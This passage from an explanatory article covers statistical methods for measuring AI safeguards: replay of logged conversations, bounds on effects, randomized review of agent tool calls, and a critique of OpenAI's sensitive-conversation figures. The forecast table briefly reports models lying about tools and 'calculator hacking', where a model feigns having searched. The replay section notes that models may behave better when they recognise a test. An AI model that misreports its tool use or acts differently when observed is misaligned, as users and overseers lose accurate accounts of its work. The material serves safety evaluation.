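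For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the pipeline and froze new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the final forecasts were still blind. The table shows six of the 20 categories.

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
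|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts never produced a violation from any of the models, so the test could not detect a change. The 80% reduction in the running example's log is a fivefold change, well within the range where replay did best.

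The simulation was less useful for predicting small changes. Overall, it did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was no lower. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed bias in the pipeline. A company testing a safeguard that does almost nothing could mistake such a bias for a modest effect.

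Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which is weak evidence of accuracy because some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every release. Any method that reflects these differences will get a high correlation. The size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5.

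The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The rate was forecast to fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 per 100,000 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any gap between the replayed rate and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the replay environment, for instance from tools that behave differently than in the product. To isolate the effect of different prompts, the team then compared GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from its own users with its replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's users. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

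This is encouraging, because engineers can repair an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was a text-generating pipeline that differed from the one in the product, and they have since fixed it. But the 2.5 comes from a single release in which the old and new models were similar, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that replay would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

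A model may behave better if it recognizes a test, so another advantage of simulated traffic over ordinary tests is that it is harder to distinguish from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations.

The ChatGPT simulation left out users who do not share their data, temporary chats, business customers, developers who reach the model through the API, OpenAI's own staff, and conversations with attached files. Replay therefore gives no estimate for conversations that reviewers cannot read, and a company still needs a cap or another assumption for them. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

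Outsiders can try a less accurate version of replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for releasing their chats. Estimates from replaying 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The estimates were correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use this method to question a company's claim of a very large effect, but could hardly use it to check a claim of a 20% reduction.

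### Replaying the running example

Suppose the company takes the 600,000 conversations that had the safeguard and replays them on the old model, and a grader finds 6 harmful conversations per 1,000, compared with the 2 observed with the safeguard. The estimated effect for these users is 2 − 6 = −4 per 1,000, half the −8 from the plain comparison. The other half reflects who chose which model, because the people who actually used the old model had a harm rate of 10 per 1,000, compared with 6 in the replay.

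If the replayed rate may be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, q0 lies between 0.006 / 2.5 = 0.0024 and 0.006 × 2.5 = 0.015. The effect for these users then lies between

0.002 − 0.015 = −0.013 and 0.002 − 0.0024 = −0.0004.

The safeguard reduces harm among them, though perhaps by very little. The break-even factor is 3, the ratio of 6 to 2. If the error could be as large as in the calculator-hacking forecast, a factor of 21, the range would run from −0.124 to 0.0017 and include zero. Replaying more conversations would not narrow this range.

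The company can check part of the error by replaying the guarded model on its own conversations, which should reproduce the observed 2 per 1,000. If the result is 3, the environment inflates the harm rate by half. If it does the same for the old model, the corrected q0 is 4 per 1,000 and the effect is −2 per 1,000. This check misses any error that affects only one of the models, such as when the grader detects one model's failures more easily than the other's.

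These figures cover only the 600,000 conversations. The average effect over all conversations is −0.0028 + 0.4 × q1 − 0.6 × q0, and q1 is still unknown. With the replayed range for q0 and the 4% cap on q1, the average effect lies between −0.0118 and 0.0118. If the safeguard does not raise the average harm rate among the old model's users, q1 is at most 0.010 and the upper end drops to −0.0002.

The company could also try to estimate q1 by replaying the other 400,000 conversations on the guarded model, but this can fail completely. In the story of the determined minority (5% of the old model's users, who succeed 20% of the time with either model), the true q1 is 1%. Suppose the guarded model refuses all of their opening requests and they succeed only by trying again. A replay of the opening requests then finds no harm, so the safeguard seems to eliminate the problem even though it has no effect.

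Allowing for a factor of 2.5, or of 100, would not repair this, because zero times any factor is still zero. A better allowance adds the harm that could follow a refusal:

q1 ≤ replayed harm rate + share of conversations refused × highest plausible success rate after a refusal.

If no harm occurs in the replay, 5% of conversations are refused and the success rate is at most 20%, the ceiling is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, which is the true value in this example. Replay supplies the amount of harm and the share of conversations refused. The success rate must still come from an assumption or from observing real users, so replay narrows the bounds without replacing them.

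### Adding a small experiment

If a reviewer can judge an output from the text alone, replay and a good grader are enough for the next response. Many outcomes also depend on the reader, for example whether a user complains or follows dangerous instructions. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under five assumptions, replay together with a randomized experiment identifies a model's average outcome for such cases too. Replay shows what each model would write, and the experiment shows how people respond to what they read. Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment among users who made request x and received reply m. Then

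value of a model = average, over requests x and the model's replayed replies m, of r(x, m).

Suppose the outcome is whether a user tries out dangerous instructions, according to a follow-up survey. In replay, the old model gives full instructions for a certain request 30% of the time, and the guarded model does so 5% of the time. In the experiment, 4% of the users who get full instructions try them, and nobody else does. The attempt rate is therefore 0.30 × 0.04 = 1.2% with the old model and 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% with the guarded one, so the safeguard prevents 10 attempts per 1,000 such requests.

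In the log, the share who try the instructions might be 10% instead of 4%, because people who mean to use them choose the model that supplies them. Using 10% would give rates of 3.0% and 0.5%, a benefit of 25 per 1,000.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The experiment assigns models at random. | Users switch back to the model they prefer. |
| A2 | Replayed replies match what the model would write in the product, and the experiment includes replies of the same kinds. | The replay lacks a working web search. |
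| A3 | The log, the experiment and the target share one outcome, and a given user responds to a given reply in the same way in each. | People who know they are in an experiment complain more. |
| A4 | Given the request and the model, the user's hidden traits do not affect the output. | The conversation has several turns. |
| A5 | The requests in the experiment are typical of the population of interest. | Only volunteers take part. |

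In the proof, A1 and A4 ensure that, among users with the same request, the reply a user gets in the experiment is unrelated to the user's hidden traits, so the 4% reflects the reply and not the kind of person who received it. A3 lets the company apply the 4% to ordinary use. A2 justifies the 30% and the 5%, and A5 lets the company average over the experiment's requests.

A4 is plausible for a single reply, since the model receives only the text, but it fails when the output is a whole conversation. Two people might ask the guarded model the same forbidden question and get the same refusal. One was curious and leaves, while the other rewords the question until the model answers. The final transcript depends on how determined each person was, which the opening request does not show. Even in a randomized experiment, the people who end up with instructions will be unusually determined, and r(x,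 m) will overstate how often an average reader would use them. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore limit their theorem to single exchanges. A memory feature that gives the model information about its user can also break A4, unless the company stores that information and counts it as part of the request.

When A4 fails, a simple comparison of the two randomized groups is still valid, because every conversation runs to its end. The only drawback is that the company can't rely on replay, so it needs a larger experiment.

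The confounded log plays a minor role, in that it can reduce sampling error once the experiment and the replay have determined what to estimate. Jin and Syrgkanis illustrate this by testing methods for choosing among models that summarize news articles, using a simulated log and a simulated experiment. They measured regret, the quality lost by recommending a model other than the best one. With 2,000 log records and 20 experimental ones, the best method that used the log had a regret of 0.0128, against 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental records, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. They still advise companies to confirm any decision with a live randomized test.

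### Randomizing review within an agent's run

An AI agent, which carries out a task by calling tools such as a customer database, is harder to replay than a chatbot because each call can change the database and one run may include hundreds of calls. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) instead randomizes a safety measure within the run. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, a coin flip decides whether the call goes through directly or a stronger model reviews it first. The reviewer can approve the call, replace it or, in some cases, suggest a question for the user. A single run therefore contains many small experiments, and its later steps are real consequences of the earlier ones.

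The benefit of reviewing one call depends on what happens to the calls after it, because a later review might catch the same mistake. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of a review both when later reviews remain random and when no later call is reviewed. They also estimate the gain from a fixed rule, such as reviewing every cancellation, over never reviewing. The first estimate requires little more than the known probability of review, but the other two require assuming a particular form for how the effect varies with the history of the run.

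They tried the design on τ-bench Retail, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. For an agent based on GPT-5 nano, review made success more likely both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. Among individual tools, the evidence of a benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items but not for changing payments. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, review had almost no effect on average across calls that read data, but it helped when the agent looked up account details. A company that tested only the average effect could have stopped reviewing those lookups even though review improved them.

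The researchers also checked their modelling assumptions by running nine rules directly, 456 times each. The model and the direct runs both estimated a gain for all nine rules, and for eight of them the direct estimate fell inside the interval the model had predicted from 2,280 randomized runs.

In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing calls that involved time and calculations raised GPT-5 nano's score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the one tool that builds a timestamp from a date, the gain was 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). The second interval excludes zero, but the study reports 49 groups of calls for this benchmark, and two or three of their intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance even if review had no effect. Sawarni and colleagues recommend treating such findings only as candidates for a separate trial.

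Both agents were small models, the users were simulated, and the outcome was success at the task, which is far more common than harm. Each run yields only one outcome no matter how many calls are randomized, so a rare outcome stays just as rare. The design also assumes that one run does not affect another, which would fail if real agents shared a database.

### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

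Randomly assigning a safeguard leaves some people without it. If the company already believes that refusal training prevents harm, it is exposing those people to a danger it could have removed, usually without telling them. Medical researchers commonly answer the same objection to their trials by pointing to uncertainty about which treatment is better. That answer applies here if refusals also block legitimate questions or lead people to invent cover stories or switch to other providers. It is much weaker for a safeguard that stops a model from encouraging suicide, for example, because the possible harm is grave and a needless refusal does little harm.

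The size of the sacrifice is easy to estimate. For a rare harm with rates p1 with the safeguard and p0 without it, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level needs about

n = 7.84 × (p0 + p1) / (p0 − p1)²

conversations per group. With rates of 2 and 10 per 1,000, n is about 1,470. The group without the safeguard would have n × (p0 − p1), or about 12, more harmful conversations than if it had been protected. If both rates were a hundred times lower, the trial would need a hundred times as many conversations, but the extra harm would still be about 12, because it depends only on the ratio of the rates. For a safeguard that halves harm it is about 24, and for one that cuts harm by 20% about 71.

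Allowing twelve insulting replies may be acceptable to learn whether a safeguard works for millions of people, but allowing twelve conversations that encourage suicide is not. By this figure, a trial also requires the fewest harmful responses when the safeguard is very effective, which is when withholding it is hardest to defend.

Some designs avoid or soften the objection. If a company can't give everyone the safeguard on the same day, it can choose the order by lottery without withholding anything people would otherwise have had. It can also give everyone the existing protection and randomize only an addition to it, or stop the trial as soon as the answer is clear.

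Another option is to use the randomness already present in a chatbot's replies. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, observe that chatbots constantly run "micro experiments", because the same request can produce different replies. An analyst can draw more replies from the same model to estimate how likely a user was to get a reply with some feature, such as a refusal. Comparing users who were refused by chance with users who were answered by chance could then show how often people try again after a refusal, which replay could not show. This does not require withholding a safeguard from anyone, but it only works for requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

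Replay is easiest to justify ethically for chatbots, because no user sees the harmful text it generates. The company must still reuse people's conversations, so Williams and colleagues included only users who had allowed this and removed identifying details first. Replay can be dangerous for agents, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict, such as leaking data or damaging files. The OpenAI team therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses when it replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A judge mistook the imitation for the real session in only 11.6% of comparisons when the imitating model had no extra information, and in 49.5% when it had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only connections. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge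 could not tell them apart.

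## Combining every flaw in one calculation

A real log is likely to have all three flaws at once: users' choice of model, unreviewable conversations and unreported harms. The calculations so far mostly corrected for one flaw and assumed the others were absent. Adding those corrections together would usually give the wrong total because the flaws interact.

### Why the corrections do not add up

Suppose the log shows 2 harmful conversations per 1,000 among those that reviewers can open. If the 20% they cannot open are up to five times as harmful, the overall rate is at most 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per 1,000, an increase of 1.6. If reviewers can open everything but only half of all harms reach the log, the rate is 4, an increase of 2. If the log has both flaws, the true rate is 4 among the conversations reviewers can open and up to 20 among the rest, so the overall rate is at most 0.8 × 4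 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2. Adding the two separate increases to the logged rate gives only 5.6, which is too low a limit.

Other shortcuts make the range too wide. The staged rollout with the 4% cap put the average effect between −0.0166 and −0.0006. If the company then learns that exactly half of all harms reach the log under either model, it might double both ends and report −0.0332 to −0.0012. But the cap limits true harm, whether logged or not, so only the logged part of the formula should double:

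average effect = 2 × (−0.0046) + 0.1 × n − 0.3 × a.

As before, n is the harm rate that users who switched back would have had with the safeguard, and a is the harm rate that users who found the guarded model on their own would have had without it. The correct range is −0.0212 to −0.0052, half as wide as the doubled range.

Worst cases calculated separately may also contradict each other. Jonzon and colleagues give an extreme example with two groups formed at random. Everyone in the first group has the treatment and the outcome, and everyone in the second has the outcome without the treatment. Manski's formula gives a lowest possible effect of 0 in the first group and −1 in the second, which averages −0.5 for groups of equal size. But because the groups are random, the effect must be the same in both, and in this example it can only be 0.

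### Searching all possible populations

An analyst can avoid these mistakes by considering whole populations and keeping only those that fit all the data and assumptions at once. Balke and Pearl did this for a randomized offer with sixteen types of people. *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to almost any problem with discrete variables. Cooper and colleagues used its software, autobounds, to re-examine the police stops.

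The user declares the quantity of interest, a causal graph, any further assumptions, and the data. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow wherever one variable may affect another. A chat company's graph would have arrows from the offer to the model used, from the model to harm, and from both the model and harm to the log entry. It would also include a hidden trait of the company's users that may affect everything except the offer. Because an arrow only allows for an effect, the strong assumptions are the arrows the company leaves out.

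The program then lists the types of conversation that the graph allows. A log entry can depend on the model and harm in sixteen ways, so the sixteen types from the rollout become 256. If the offer may also affect reporting, there are 4,096 types.

Many assumptions keep the problem linear, meaning that the program only multiplies the shares of types by known numbers and adds the results. The assumption that at least half of harms reach the log is linear, because it requires logged harms to be at least 0.5 times all harms. Assuming that both models have the same reporting rate makes the problem polynomial, because it sets one ratio of unknown shares equal to another, and clearing the fractions leaves unknowns multiplied by each other. Two independent hidden causes in the graph also make the problem polynomial, because the probability of a combination of their values is the product of two unknown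 probabilities.

Polynomial problems are harder because the effect may have several peaks across the possible populations. An ordinary optimizer can stop at a low peak and miss a higher one, which would make the reported range too narrow. Autobounds avoids this with branch-and-bound, which divides the possible populations into regions. In each region, it replaces the curved formula for the effect with two straight lines, one entirely below the curve and one entirely above it. The extremes of straight lines are easy to find, and the lowest and highest across all regions form an outer range that must contain the sharp bounds.

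Meanwhile, an ordinary optimizer searches for actual populations with very low or very high effects. The lowest and highest effects it finds are the ends of an inner range. If the upper line in some region never rises above an effect already found elsewhere, the search for the highest effect can skip that region. The program splits the remaining regions and repeats the process. The outer range shrinks and the inner one grows, and the bounds are sharp when the two ranges meet.

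A user who stops the search early can report the outer range, which is valid but perhaps wider than necessary. Suppose the outer range runs from −0.030 to 0.006 and the inner range from −0.020 to 0.004. Their widths are 0.036 and 0.024, so the outer range is at most 50% wider than the sharp one. A regulator who only wants to know the sign of the effect can stop early if the outer range excludes zero, which settles the sign, or if the inner range contains both negative and positive effects, since more computing cannot then settle it.

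### What the software can handle

Duarte and colleagues tested the program on invented populations whose true effects they knew. In one with a randomized offer, the average effect was −0.25. When they allowed the offer to affect the outcome directly, the program bounded the effect between −0.63 and 0.37. When they correctly ruled this out, the bounds narrowed to −0.55 and −0.15. When they also wrongly assumed there were no defiers, the program found that no population could fit both the data and the assumptions. The usual estimate of the effect among compliers was −0.74, about twice the true −0.36, with nothing to indicate that an assumption was wrong.

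In three other tests, the program reproduced ranges that researchers had derived by hand for selected samples, mismeasured outcomes and missing outcomes. In a fourth, with both treatments and outcomes missing, it returned a single value, −0.25, which was correct, while Manski's bounds ran from −0.72 to 0.40. The program did better because the causal graph ruled out some of the ways data might go missing. A company that used the same graph would have to justify each exclusion.

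These problems had only a few variables and took seconds to solve. The time can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so a company could not simply enter every column of its log. All variables in the graph must also be discrete, so the newer version by Cooper and colleagues sorts a continuous outcome into five bins by default. It can also adjust for many recorded traits by grouping similar cases, but it cannot yet account for clustering, which matters if one user has many conversations.

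Rare harms may also make the calculation unreliable. For the police data, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that officers stopped at least 2% of the people they encountered, because the program becomes unstable when it divides by a number close to zero. A company estimating an effect only among harmful conversations would be dividing by a number far smaller than 2%.

### The rollout with every flaw

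The running example is simple enough to do by hand. Let m be the share of conversations that reviewers cannot open, the same in every group, and let u1 and u0 be the harm rates in these conversations with and without the safeguard. There are no false reports, and the reporting rates s1 and s0 depend only on the model. The two harm rates for the whole population are then

with the safeguard: (1 − m) × 0.0018 / s1 + 0.9 × m × u1 + 0.1 × n,

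without it: (1 − m) × 0.0064 / s0 + 0.7 × m × u0 + 0.3 × a.

The first line uses the half with the offer, where 90% had the safeguard, and the second uses the other half, where 70% did not have it. The 4% cap applies to all four unseen rates (u1, u0, n and a).

| Assumptions, in addition to the cap | Lowest effect | Highest effect | Is the sign settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reporting, every conversation reviewable | −0.0166 | −0.0006 | Yes, by the cap |
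| Reporting of at least 50%, free to differ by model | −0.0230 | 0.0012 | No |
| Reporting of at least 50%, equal for both models | −0.0212 | −0.0006 | Yes, by equal reporting and the cap |
| Complete reporting, 20% of conversations unreviewable | −0.0213 | 0.0075 | No |
| Reporting of at least 50%, free to differ, and 20% unreviewable | −0.0264 | 0.0090 | No |

When reporting is complete and nothing is missing, the difference between the two lines reduces to the earlier formula for the rollout, so the first row repeats the range already found. In every row, the effect is highest when n is 4% and a is 0, and lowest when n is 0 and a is 4%.

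If the reporting rates can differ, the effect is highest when the log misses half of the guarded model's harms and none of the old model's:

(0.0036 + 0.004) − 0.0064 = 0.0012.

It is lowest when the log misses half of the old model's harms and none of the guarded model's:

0.0018 − (0.0128 + 0.012) = −0.0230.

If the reporting rates are equal, underreporting can only make the benefit look smaller than it is. The logged part of the effect is −0.0046 / s, where s is the reporting rate, so it ranges from −0.0092 at 50% reporting to −0.0046 at 100%. The upper bound on the effect is therefore the same as with complete reporting, and the lower bound is −0.0092 − 0.012 = −0.0212.

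If 20% of conversations are unreviewable, the logged parts shrink to 0.00144 and 0.00512. The highest and lowest effects are

(0.00144 + 0.0072 + 0.004) − 0.00512 = 0.0075,

0.00144 − (0.00512 + 0.0056 + 0.012) = −0.0213.

This flaw does the most to make the sign uncertain, because the missing conversations with the safeguard make up 18% of the half with the offer and may be 20 times as harmful as those reviewers can read. The upper end would reach zero with only 1.5% of conversations missing. The company could restore a negative sign with 20% missing by lowering the cap to 1.3%, but that is below the 1.6% harm rate that users who switched back had without the safeguard. A better plan is to find out why the conversations are missing, since the result in the first row would hold again if outcomes were missing at random.

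Looking at the population behind each end of a range also helps, and autobounds can now print it. Cooper and colleagues did this for a study of whether voting is habit-forming. In the population behind the lowest possible average effect, voting in a primary would deter more than half of people from voting in the next general election. Few political scientists would believe that, and an assumption that excludes it would narrow the range.

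In the rollout, the highest effect with unequal reporting requires a to be 0. This means that users who found the guarded model on their own would have had no harmful conversations without the safeguard, so the safeguard caused all the harmful conversations they had. If we assume that the safeguard does not raise the average harm rate in this group, a is at least 0.002 / s1, or 0.4% when s1 is 50%. This adds 0.0012 to the harm rate without the safeguard, and the highest effect falls from 0.0012 to exactly 0.

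### Break-even plots

A table of ranges depends on the limits that its author chose, such as 50% and 4%. A break-even plot starts from the conclusion and shows how weak the assumptions can become before the data stop supporting it. If the old model's harms are fully logged, the highest effect in the rollout is zero when

0.0018 / s1 + 0.004 = 0.0064, or s1 = 0.0018 / 0.0024 = 75%.

The conclusion that the safeguard reduces harm therefore holds if the log records more than 75% of the guarded model's harms. This threshold assumes that the log records all of the old model's harms, which is the worst case for the company. If it records only 80% of the old model's harms, the threshold drops to 45%.

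With two uncertain quantities, the break-even values form a curve. Keeping s0 at 100% and letting the cap c vary gives c = 0.064 − 0.018 / s1:

| Reporting rate with the safeguard | Break-even cap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 4.4% |
| 75% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 1.9% |

On a plot with the reporting rate on one axis and the cap on the other, the safeguard reduces harm at every point below the curve. Readers can find their own beliefs on the plot without accepting the company's. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) calls this curve the breakdown frontier. Unlimited data would determine the frontier exactly, even though they would still leave the effect in a range, so the frontier's sampling error can be treated like that of an ordinary single-valued estimate.

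The voting study's result looks fragile on such a plot. Researchers had sent letters that put social pressure on people to vote in a primary, and a later analysis used the letters as an instrument for voting. Its estimate assumes that the letters affected turnout in the next election only through voting in the primary. Cooper and colleagues allowed this assumption to fail for a growing share of people, and the sign of the effect among compliers could no longer be determined once that share slightly exceeded 1%. The letters had raised later turnout by only about 1 percentage point, so direct effects on 1% of people could account for the whole increase.

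### Keeping analysts from choosing convenient assumptions

All five ranges in the combined table come from the same rollout, so a company might publish only the one that assumes equal reporting, and a critic only the one that allows for missing conversations. Cooper and colleagues suggest stating the assumptions once the quantity of interest is defined, perhaps in a pre-registration (a dated public plan). For a safeguard, the plan could include the causal graph, the limits on each unseen rate and the evidence for those limits, before anyone compares harms between the two halves of the rollout.

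Some limits could come from a rule instead of a judgement. For example, the plan could define the lowest allowed reporting rate as the lower end of the 95% interval from a random audit. Someone with no stake in the result could set the cap. The company should also publish the counts for each combination of offer, model and log entry, so that outsiders can apply their own limits.

Break-even plots leave the analyst fewer choices, but the analyst still decides what to hold fixed. The curve above assumes that reviewers can open every conversation. If 20% of conversations are unreviewable, the break-even cap at complete reporting falls from 4.6% to 1.3%. A plan should therefore specify the plots as well as the ranges.

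### Adding sampling error

The ends of the range are estimates, and with complete reporting and the 4% cap, each has a standard error of about 0.00013. A confidence interval can cover either the whole range or only the true effect inside it. Imbens and Manski argued in 2004 for covering the true effect, which a shorter interval can do. If the true effect is at one end of a wide range, only an error in estimating that end can make the interval miss it. Extending each end by 1.64 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96 therefore still gives 95% confidence.

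For the rollout, this gives an interval from −0.0168 to −0.0004. Sampling error adds about 0.0002 at each end of a range 0.016 wide, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unseen outcomes. Sampling error could still matter because the upper end is so close to zero. With 100,000 conversations instead of a million, the interval would just include zero. Molinari adds that a policymaker who wants a decision to be safe under every possible effect may prefer an interval that covers the whole range. Here, that would change the interval by less than 0.0001 at either end.

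The multiplier of 1.64 is too small if the range is narrow compared with the sampling error. At a width of zero it would give only 90% confidence, so Imbens and Manski raise it toward 1.96 as the estimated width shrinks. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, explains that their method needs a further condition, which holds in practice when the estimated upper end can never fall below the lower one. The first range in the combined table meets this condition because its estimated width is 4% of a sum of shares, which cannot be negative. For other cases, Stoye proposed alternative intervals in 2009, one of which does not need the condition, according to *On the power properties of inference for parameters with interval identified sets* (2024).

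Taking the minimum or maximum of several estimates can make the calculated range too narrow, as with the monotone instrument. The upper end of the Balke-Pearl range is the smallest of eight expressions. If two expressions have the same true value and independent errors, the smaller estimate is on average 0.56 standard errors too low. The smallest of eight such estimates is on average 1.42 standard errors too low.

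Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2013) correct each estimate for its precision before taking the minimum. As Molinari explains, their estimated upper end is at least as likely to be above the true one as below it, and their estimated lower end is at least as likely to be below the true one as above it. The correction would change almost nothing in the running example, because the two smallest expressions, 0.0954 and 0.1002, are about 38 standard errors apart and chance is very unlikely to change which is smaller. In a pilot with 2,800 conversations, they would be only about two standard errors apart.

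The bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly redrawing the data, can also fail for minima and maxima. Cooper and colleagues instead recalculate the range on many smaller subsamples. In simulations, the part of the interval due to sampling error was 3.8 to 7.1 times narrower than with the original method in autobounds. However, by default each subsample's size is the total number of cases raised to the power of two thirds, which is 10,000 for a million conversations. On average, such a subsample would include only three harmful conversations that had the safeguard but came from the half without the offer, and about one subsample in twenty would include none. A company with rare harms should choose larger subsamples or another method.

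The original method by Duarte and colleagues may be the safer choice for small counts. It accepts any population whose shares fall within confidence limits around the observed shares, rather than requiring an exact match. One version of these limits is valid in samples of any size, while another relies on a normal approximation that is poor when a cell contains only a few harms. The first version gives wide intervals, which usually included zero in tests with 1,000 cases, although the true range was −0.55 to −0.15.

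### When no population fits

Sometimes the program finds no population consistent with the data and the assumptions. Suppose an analyst assumes that only 10% of harms under the old model are logged, and also applies the 4% cap to every group of users. Users who switched back had a logged harm rate of 1.6%, which would mean a true rate of 16%. That exceeds the cap, so the two assumptions cannot both be true.

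An empty set means that at least one assumption is false, but it does not show which one, and it does not mean that the safeguard has no effect. Cooper and colleagues got an empty set for a study of bombing in the Vietnam War that used earlier insurgent control of a village as an instrument for whether it was bombed. Either earlier control affected later control directly or some hidden factor affected both. The original analysis had implied that bombing changed control by 9 points on a 5-point scale, which is impossible.

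Assumptions that almost contradict each other are more dangerous, because they can produce a very narrow range. If the analyst assumes a reporting rate of at most 41% instead of at most 10%, the cap allows only rates between 40% and 41%. This range is narrow because the two guesses barely fit together, but it can be mistaken for precise knowledge of the reporting rate.

Sampling error can make the two situations hard to tell apart, since chance alone may push the estimated lower end above the upper one. Stoye's 2020 interval is never empty or extremely short. When the two estimated ends have independent errors, the analyst extends each outward by 1.64 of its standard errors. The analyst also averages the two ends, weighting them by their standard errors, and extends the average by 1.96 of its own standard errors in each direction. The reported interval is the union of the two resulting ranges.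 If the assumptions are false, it still covers a compromise between the two ends, though Stoye concedes that this compromise may not correspond to anything of interest.

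## Testing a published claim: ChatGPT and sensitive conversations

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that an update to ChatGPT had reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The announcement concerns a real safeguard and includes results from ordinary use, so it is a good test case for the formulas. Some of them need only the published percentages, but others need counts that OpenAI has not released.

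### What OpenAI changed and what it compared

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI train ChatGPT's default model to recognize distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help. OpenAI released the new version on 3 October and compared it with the 15 August version of GPT-5. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

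The update covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to the chatbot and neglects relationships or obligations. For each area OpenAI wrote a guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing such conversations and the responses it does and does not want. A response fails if it does not fully comply with the guide. This outcome is broader than forbidden text because a harmless reply can also fail.

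These conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. The shares of messages were lower, between 0.01% and 0.05%.

At such low rates, a detector produces many false alarms. OpenAI describes a trade-off between recall (sensitivity) and precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.99% would flag 80 of them, along with about 100 ordinary messages, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

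OpenAI also warns that its taxonomies change and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A wider definition can lower the failure rate even if the model stays the same. For example, if a model fails in 10% of 1,000 severe conversations, and a new taxonomy adds 2,000 milder ones in which it fails 1% of the time, the rate drops from 10% to 4%. OpenAI does not state whether it scored the August and October responses with the same version of each taxonomy.

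### Three measures of the improvement

OpenAI reported its automated test results as compliance rates. A rise in compliance from 27% to 92% means that failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 65 / 73, or 89%. The table converts all three results this way.

| Reduction in failures | Production traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Automated tests, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
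|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 39% (677 responses) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% (507 responses) |

The production figures come closest to what a regulator wants to know, because they weight each kind of conversation by its share of real use. They also have every flaw of log data. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credits the 65% to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together, so it is not the effect of the new training alone. Moving conversations between models could account for part of it. If half of these conversations took place on a model that fails 9% of the time and half on one that fails 3% of the time, sending them all to the better model would halve the overall failure rate without improving either model.

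The automated tests give both versions the same conversations, which removes differences between users. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Selecting cases this way can favour a new model. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 20% of prompts, independently of each other. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 20% of the time, an apparent reduction of 80%.

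The result also depends on which test OpenAI uses. The addendum lists two other self-harm tests for the same two versions of the model, on which failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%. Those are reductions of 47% and 44%, compared with 61% in the announcement.

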